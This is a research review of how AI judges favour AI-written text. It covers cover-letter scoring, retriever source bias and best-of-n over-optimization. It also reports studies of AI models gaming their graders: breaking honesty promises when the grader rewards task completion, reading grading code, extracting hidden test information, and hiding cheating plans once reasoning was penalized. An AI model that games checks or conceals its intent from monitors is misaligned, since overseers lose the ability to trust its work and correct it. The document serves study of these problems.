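In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) returned to the hiring question with newer systems, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The study included no human-written letters, so it can test which AI an applicant should use but not whether to use one.

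The judges largely preferred the same letters. When they saw only the letters, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.45 points above average and Llama-3.1-8B's 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points. With the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above the average score it gave, GPT-5-mini rated its own 0.19 above, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own about average. Shared preferences explain part of these gaps, since the judges as a group also gave GPT-5-mini's letters an extra 0.12 points.

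To test whether such small differences could lose someone an interview, Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by their CVs, then gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another. With the worst combination of models, an average of 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the choice of model. Adding letters displaced about two of the 25 even when everyone used the same model, so the worst combination roughly doubled the existing error.

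The researchers treat these differences as bias because the candidate is the same in each case. But the two least popular writers were small models that can run on a laptop, and they may have written worse letters. Measurable features of the text explained nearly all the differences between writers. The judges most favored letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and also rewarded readability.

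Employers could reduce the problem by always giving the judge the full CV, but they would still need to test the judge with CVs included. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to the choice of writer when it saw only letters and the least sensitive when it also saw CVs, while DeepSeek V3.2 became more sensitive with CVs.

### Do search engines favor AI text?

Researchers have also tested the software that finds pages for AI assistants. A neural retriever converts queries and passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites several studies in which neural retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a pattern researchers call source bias. Programs that match words, such as BM25, did not consistently rank either type of passage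 higher.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) disputes the idea that neural retrievers inherently prefer AI text. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search data, made retrievers favor AI passages, but training on another collection, NQ320K, made them favor human ones, and training on a third had no consistent effect. The paper also disputes the proposed explanation that retrievers favor text with low perplexity, which means text that is predictable to a language model, because perplexity did not predict the retrievers' preferences.

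*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) explains how training could cause this preference. A retriever learns from examples of passages that do or don't answer a query. If the passages that answer it also tend to be tidier, for example, the retriever may learn to rank tidy text higher, and AI-written text is usually tidy. The effect may depend on how the search company trained its retriever, so a site owner can't assume that rewriting a page with AI will help people find it.

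### Pressure to write with AI

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the study of products, papers and films, advises people who suspect that an AI will judge their work to show it to an AI first and revise it until the AI favors it, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of this a "gate tax", since people who can't pay for a good model may lose out to those who can. The tax may be small where free chatbots write well enough. In the cover letter study, the judges that were given only letters favored those from GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, almost as much as those from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

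Applicants seldom know which model an employer uses, but the evidence suggests they usually don't need to, because a letter that one model rates highly will probably do well with others. Żatuchin also cites a finding that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preferences about web content. Applicants are therefore mainly under pressure to use some capable model, and the pressure is greatest for those who write their own letters. As with self-praise in résumés, the advantage shrinks as more applicants do this, but those who don't are still penalized.

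Xu and colleagues predict a "lock-in" effect, in which the style of the dominant models takes over applicants' writing. Their experiment covered only single decisions, so it can't show whether this is happening. Pagan and colleagues cite a finding by Awasthi and colleagues that feedback from language models makes application materials more alike. In their own study, all eleven models wrote cover letters in a formal and extremely positive style, with average scores between 6 and 21 on a 100-point readability scale where higher scores mean easier text. The letters still differed by job and candidate, and the study had no human letters for comparison, so it can't show how much variety AI removes.

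The judges' preference for letters close to the job advertisement could reduce that variety further. If 50 applicants revise toward the same advertisement, their letters will become more alike, each repeating the employer's requirements. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model for judging so that it never grades its own text. That can work in a laboratory, but an employer can't stop applicants from using the same model, and a different judge may have the same preferences anyway.

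## AI writers optimized against AI evaluators

A job applicant might revise a letter five or six times until a chatbot rates it highly. Software can repeat this process thousands of times. One language model writes many versions of a text, an LLM judge scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. A seller might publish that version as a product description. An AI company might instead train the writing model on it so that the model's next drafts score higher from the start.

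The judge's mistakes matter more here than in ordinary grading. When a teacher badly overrates one essay in 100, the mistake affects one grade, but a program that writes 100 essays and keeps the one with the highest score will probably pick the overrated one.

### The best of 100 drafts

Suppose the judge's score for each draft is its quality plus an error:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{error}$$

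Quality and error vary independently from draft to draft, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This judge is fairly good, since its scores have a 0.71 correlation with quality.

The highest of 100 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores are more spread out than that, with a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 drafts scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and the other half is luck. Its quality is therefore only about 1.8. If the error has a standard deviation of σ and the highest of n standard normal draws averages m, the winner's average quality is:

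$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

| Drafts | Best score, σ = 1 | Its quality | Best score, σ = 2 | Its quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The worse judge gives its winner a higher score, so a seller who saw only the scores would choose the 5.6 over the 3.5 and get a worse text. Still, a text with a quality of 1.8 is better than about 96% of drafts, so the search was worth doing. In this model, writing more drafts always helps, though each tenfold increase helps less than the one before.

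Very large errors almost never happen when errors are normally distributed. A judge whose errors have heavier tails may be about right most of the time but occasionally wrong by a huge amount. For example, one draft in 100 might contain a phrase that adds 10 points to its score without improving its quality.

| Drafts | Winner's quality without the phrase | Winner's quality with the phrase in 1% of drafts |
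|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Among 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and any draft that contains it wins, however bad it is. The winner from 100 drafts is therefore worse, on average, than the winner from 10. With 1,000 drafts, about ten contain the phrase, and the judge can at least choose the best of those. If there were always a rarer phrase with an even bigger effect, the winner's quality would fall toward that of a random draft as the number of drafts grew.

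### How over-optimization works

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage when raising the proxy score lowers the true score. To find where this stage begins, researchers need to know the true quality of many texts, and human ratings are expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human raters by replacing them with a "gold-standard" reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two texts people will prefer. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimized a writing model against these imitations, and scored the results with the gold model.

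They tried both picking the best of n drafts and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For the best of n drafts, it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d measures how far the selected texts have moved from the model's ordinary output. It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for the best of n drafts is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β describe how much the search gains at first and how quickly the judge's errors eat up the gain. With invented values of 1 and 0.3, the formula gives these results:

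| Drafts | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | −0.26 |

In this example, it would be best to stop at 43 drafts. The score available to the program would keep rising with more drafts, but the highest-scoring draft out of a million would be worse than one chosen at random.

The gold model was also a language model, so the experiment shows how a model trained to imitate a judge diverges from that judge, but not how far either diverges from what people want.

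*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with methods that skip the reward model and train a writer directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also tried correcting for length, since a model can often win comparisons just by writing more, but this did not reduce the over-optimization and may have made it worse. They used GPT-4's choices as their measure of true quality, so they would have missed any fault that GPT-4 overlooked.

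### Judges fooled by empty text

In the 2024 paper *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues gave the same answer to every question in popular tests where an LLM judge compares models. The answer was unrelated to the questions, but its layout confused the judge about what it was comparing. On one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, it won 86.5% of comparisons after the usual adjustment for length.

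That took deliberate design, but a model can also learn on its own during training to give empty answers that a judge accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) studied judges that check an answer against a correct one. Some accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed because the model had learned to write only these openings.

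A person who looked at a few of these answers would notice the over-optimization immediately. It is harder to see when the winning text is fluent, on topic, and only slightly dishonest.

### AI writers competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the readers thought of each version.

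Another model, GPT-4o, checked texts about 1,024 new items for false claims and other problems. The table shows the second method's results. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Texts with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
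| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou told the models to be truthful, but problems still became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both methods. The two exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate with both methods.

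Most of the increases were small. By El and Zou's measure, the number of misleading sales pitches from Llama rose 14%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. Their abstract pairs this 14% with a 6.3% rise in sales that came from the other training method, and its election figures combine results from different models. More misleading pitches also didn't always bring more sales, as the word "bargain" suggests they would. With the first method, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its sales barely changed.

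El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. So the model had learned something that works on people too, not just a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. But neither people nor simulated customers can usually tell from a pitch whether a product's battery really lasts 12 hours, and the training rewarded the model for exploiting this.

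In that study, each trained model competed only with its untrained version or with a copy trained by the other method. In a real market, every seller can run the loop. If ten sellers each publish the best of 100 drafts and a judge ranks them, the top text is in effect the best of 1,000. A seller who wrote only one draft by the same method would have about one chance in 900 of beating nine such rivals, so sellers would have to run the loop just to keep up. In the ranking competitions between human authors, people also copied the winner. AI agents that did so would copy the winning text's errors along with its strengths.

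### How training spreads a habit

If a judge keeps picking drafts that contain a certain phrase, training will make the writing model use that phrase more often, even if the model has no information that a judge exists. Similarly, a student can learn to use long words without knowing that a computer grades the essays.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows from population genetics to predict which habits will spread. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training pushes it toward those that scored above the group's average. A behavior found in a fraction π of the answers gains weight with each batch according to

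$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here Ā is how far the behavior's average score is above the group's, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose the model has only two ways to answer, and the first scores g standard deviations higher than the second. The formula then implies that the log-odds of the first behavior (the logarithm of how many times more common it is than the second) rise with each batch by:

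$$2\kappa\eta \, g \, \pi(1-\pi)$$

π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half the answers contain the behavior but about 0.01 when only 1% do, so the log-odds rise about 25 times more slowly at 1%. A rare trick can therefore stay rare for much of a training run and then spread quickly. A developer who saw the trick in only 1% of answers early in training could easily dismiss it.

The report compared its predictions with the results of 318 training runs. A behavior's initial frequency helped predict its frequency after reinforcement learning, but some behaviors became much more or less common. Predictions improved when the developers also considered how well the behavior scored.

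### Models that write for the grader

A capable model may try to work out what its grader rewards and then produce it, rather than only repeating what has worked before. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, a model aiming to please the grader acts the same as one aiming to help the user.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the wishes of its grader or its developer by changing what the model believes about them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety company Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and blog posts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.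 In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the two copies behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows.

Researchers couldn't simply ask the model or describe the grader in the prompt, because the model might recognize that it was being tested. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

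| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and less honest when it did not. A company that tested it with a grader known to reward honesty would have found it very trustworthy.

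The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less over the training run. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had just become more suggestible.

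To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. The researchers also tested a version of the model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The grader's supposed wishes shifted that version's behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

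The results for o3 are strong under these conditions, but the effect varied between tests, and safety training might have weakened it. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

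Models also show other signs of thinking about their graders. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an especially clear case, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user. On tests designed to tempt them, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in about 30% of their written reasoning. OpenAI calls this behavior "verbalized metagaming" and has a section on it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gives a personal judgment, not a measurement, that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is very good at going after what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

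### Why varied training might make this worse

A wider variety of training tasks may not solve the problem, because reward-seeking works on all of them even if no single trick does. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If one judge who likes quotations grades them all, training can reward the habit of adding quotations 1,000 times. If 100 judges with different tastes grade ten tasks each, no habit gets more than ten rewards, but working out what each judge wants can still earn 1,000.

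*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start, provided that the training was varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The o3 results fit the idea that varied training favors reward-seeking but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare narrow and varied training.

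### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other models, to understand what the model is doing. If training rewards or penalizes the content of that reasoning, the model learns to write it for an evaluator, too.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the first one's written reasoning, and training penalized any plan to cheat that it found. Openly stated plans to cheat largely disappeared, but the model kept cheating and hid its intent.

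Someone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated how well it worked. The model kept cheating without mentioning it, a little like the scientists who gave up the word "delve" but kept using ChatGPT. It need not have intended to deceive anyone, because a penalty on mentioning a cheat favors silence whether or not the model understands why. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong optimization pressure on written reasoning.

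### Judging research proposals

A judge's errors are probably larger when the material is hard to evaluate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which the researchers had strong and clearly different opinions of the two proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

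The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and two other leading models did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs that answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, and random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Those 18 pairs, which answered the same question, matter most for the closed loop, because there the judge compares many answers to one question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how directly a proposal answers the question, and a writing model could easily learn to exploit that.

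*TASTE* uses people's opinions as the correct answers, not the results of doing the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and pointed out that Fable 5 had used little text to think and no web search. With more time, either might have judged better. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat all earlier models on TasteVal, a different test of research taste, though he notes that the test has critics. These results don't show that models can't judge research, but a score of 60% is a weak basis for choosing the best of 100 proposals.

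### Retraining the judge on its own winners

Training a new judge to replace a flawed one may reproduce the flaw, because the available texts may already have been written for the old judge. In the example of the 100 drafts, the published texts have an average quality of 1.8 and an average error of 1.8. If a company trains a new judge to tell published texts from discarded drafts, half of the difference between them is the old judge's error. The new judge will learn to reward that error, and the next generation of writers will start with a judge that favors it.

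Fresh ratings from people could help the new judge learn that a favorite phrase adds nothing. But if every published text contains the phrase, the ratings can't show how people would rate a text without it, so the company would also need people to rate some discarded drafts. Even then, the AI writers would start adapting to the new judge's mistakes, much as PTE test takers seem to have switched templates after each update of Pearson's detector.

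A company can also overestimate its judge by testing it on ordinary drafts, because the judge is worse at telling apart the winning drafts, which are the ones people see. In the example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all drafts but only about 0.39 among the winners. The winners all have high scores, so the remaining differences between them depend more on luck.

### Varied judges, audits and outcomes

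Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. With the judge whose error has a standard deviation of 2, the draft it rates highest out of 100 has a quality of 1.1. Averaging the scores of four such judges with independent errors would raise this to 1.8. If shared preferences caused half of the variance in their errors, four judges would raise it to only 1.3, and even a thousand could not raise it above about 1.4.

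The cover letter experiments showed that real judges do share preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested groups of reward models and found that using a group reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because the models in a group tended to make the same mistakes. Groups of models trained separately from the first stage worked better than groups whose models differed only in the last stage. Using four judges built on the same underlying model may therefore add little over using one.

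Developers can also train a judge on the tricks they have found. Zhao and colleagues took the first few words of real answers, labeled these fragments as wrong, and trained a new judge on them. The new judge was far more resistant to empty openings but, like ETS's BABEL detector, it deals only with a known trick.

A human audit works best on the texts the AI judge scored highest. If people rated a sample of the best-of-100 texts, they would rate them about 1.8, compared with the judge's 3.5, showing the company how much of the score was error. The company could then generate fewer drafts, or stop training when the human ratings stopped improving. Audits need care when quality is hard to judge. In the TASTE study, estimated agreement among researchers was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 68% for the opinions they held strongly afterward. In El and Zou's sales experiment, an audit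 that asked people which pitch they preferred would have approved the misleading ones.

El and Zou found the false claims by comparing each text with the original product description, biography or news story. This check relies on facts outside the text, which a writer can't change by rewording. Programmers do something similar when they run code to see whether it works. But models can game this kind of check too. Højmark and colleagues found that some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on some of their tests. They also cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

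Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, a partial remedy for reward-seeking in which developers change the training instructions so that the behavior the grader rewards is closer to what the model has been asked to do. If developers can't stop a grader from rewarding a shortcut, they can permit the shortcut in the instructions. Training is then less likely to teach the model that scoring well means disobeying people. The model can still use the shortcut in situations where nobody permitted it.
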